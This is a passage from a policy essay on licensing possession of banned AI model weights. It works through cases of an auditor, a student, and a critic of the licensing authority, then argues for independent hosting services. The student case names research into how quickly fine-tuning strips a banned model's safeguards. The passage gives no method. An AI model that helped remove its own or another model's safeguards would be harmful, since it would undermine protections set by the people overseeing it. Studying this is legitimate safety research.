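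**A commercial auditor** has a client that suspects its customer service software contains a banned model under another name. The auditor needs to compare the software's weights with the original. It could probably send the client's file to a host, and would then not need a licence for the original. But the client's own file may be illegal, so the client would have 30 days from the discovery to report it. The auditor should warn the client about this before starting, because a company afraid of losing its software might otherwise ask to keep the result private, and the contract could not override the duty to report.

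A university student wants to measure how quickly fine-tuning removes a banned model's safeguards for her nine-month master's project. If the weights are public, her department could store them on a secure server and apply for permission with her supervisor. If the authority met the 45-day limit, she would have about seven and a half months left. If it took a year, as drug researchers have reported, she would graduate before receiving a decision. If the weights were never public, she should send her training program to a host.

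Her nationality could also be a problem. The American pathogen rules exclude citizens of certain countries unless they are permanent residents. A similar rule for AI models would affect many research students, and it would make little sense for weights that anyone abroad can download. A dated record of her purpose would help her if a colleague found the file and called the police, as in Rizwaan Sabir's case at Nottingham.

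**A critic of the licensing authority** believes the banned model is no more dangerous than models still on sale and wants to run the same tests on both. Clause 2 explicitly permits this, and clause 7 prevents the authority from blocking an embarrassing result. New Zealand's censor gave access to both applicants who wanted to challenge his ban on the Christchurch manifesto, so an official can handle such a request fairly.

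The authority could still refuse the critic by finding fault with her security, which outsiders may struggle to judge. It should have to identify the fault and give her a chance to fix it. If she can't, it should let her run the same tests on computers run by a host it does not control. The critic has the weakest position of the four, and her access would depend on that host and the tribunal being independent. If both answered to the minister who banned the model, the written protections would do little to help her.

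### Would only the state and large firms inspect such models?

A licensing scheme could leave most inspection to governments and the companies they regulate, because small research groups may be unable to afford a secure building. Companies also choose the evaluators who work inside them. If an official exaggerated a model's danger, or a company played it down, few people would be able to notice. Independent researchers may also ask questions that ministries and developers have little reason to pursue.

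The opposite view is that the ban is meant to keep the list of holders short. Every additional copy is another target for thieves, and LLaMA leaked after Meta gave it to researchers who had applied for it. The history of pathogen research also suggests that strict licensing doesn't have to concentrate work in a few institutions. And most outside researchers would lose little if a reliable host ran their tests for them.

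The case for restricting who may hold a model's weights is strong when only the developer has them, but much weaker when the model is already public and is banned because of its origin. Criminals and foreign governments would keep their copies, while law-abiding researchers would delete theirs and lose the ability to find the model's faults or build defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Washington was relying on procurement bans and technical defences against Chinese models. That policy lets independent researchers keep studying the models, and supporters of a possession ban would have to justify giving up that advantage.

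If a legislature bans possession, it should pay for at least two hosts that are independent of the licensing authority and of each other, so that researchers can repeat a disputed test on the second host's copy. Each host would be an attractive target and would need expensive security, but two well-protected copies would be easier to defend than hundreds in university departments. The hosts should also reserve free computing time for students and others who could not otherwise afford to run tests.
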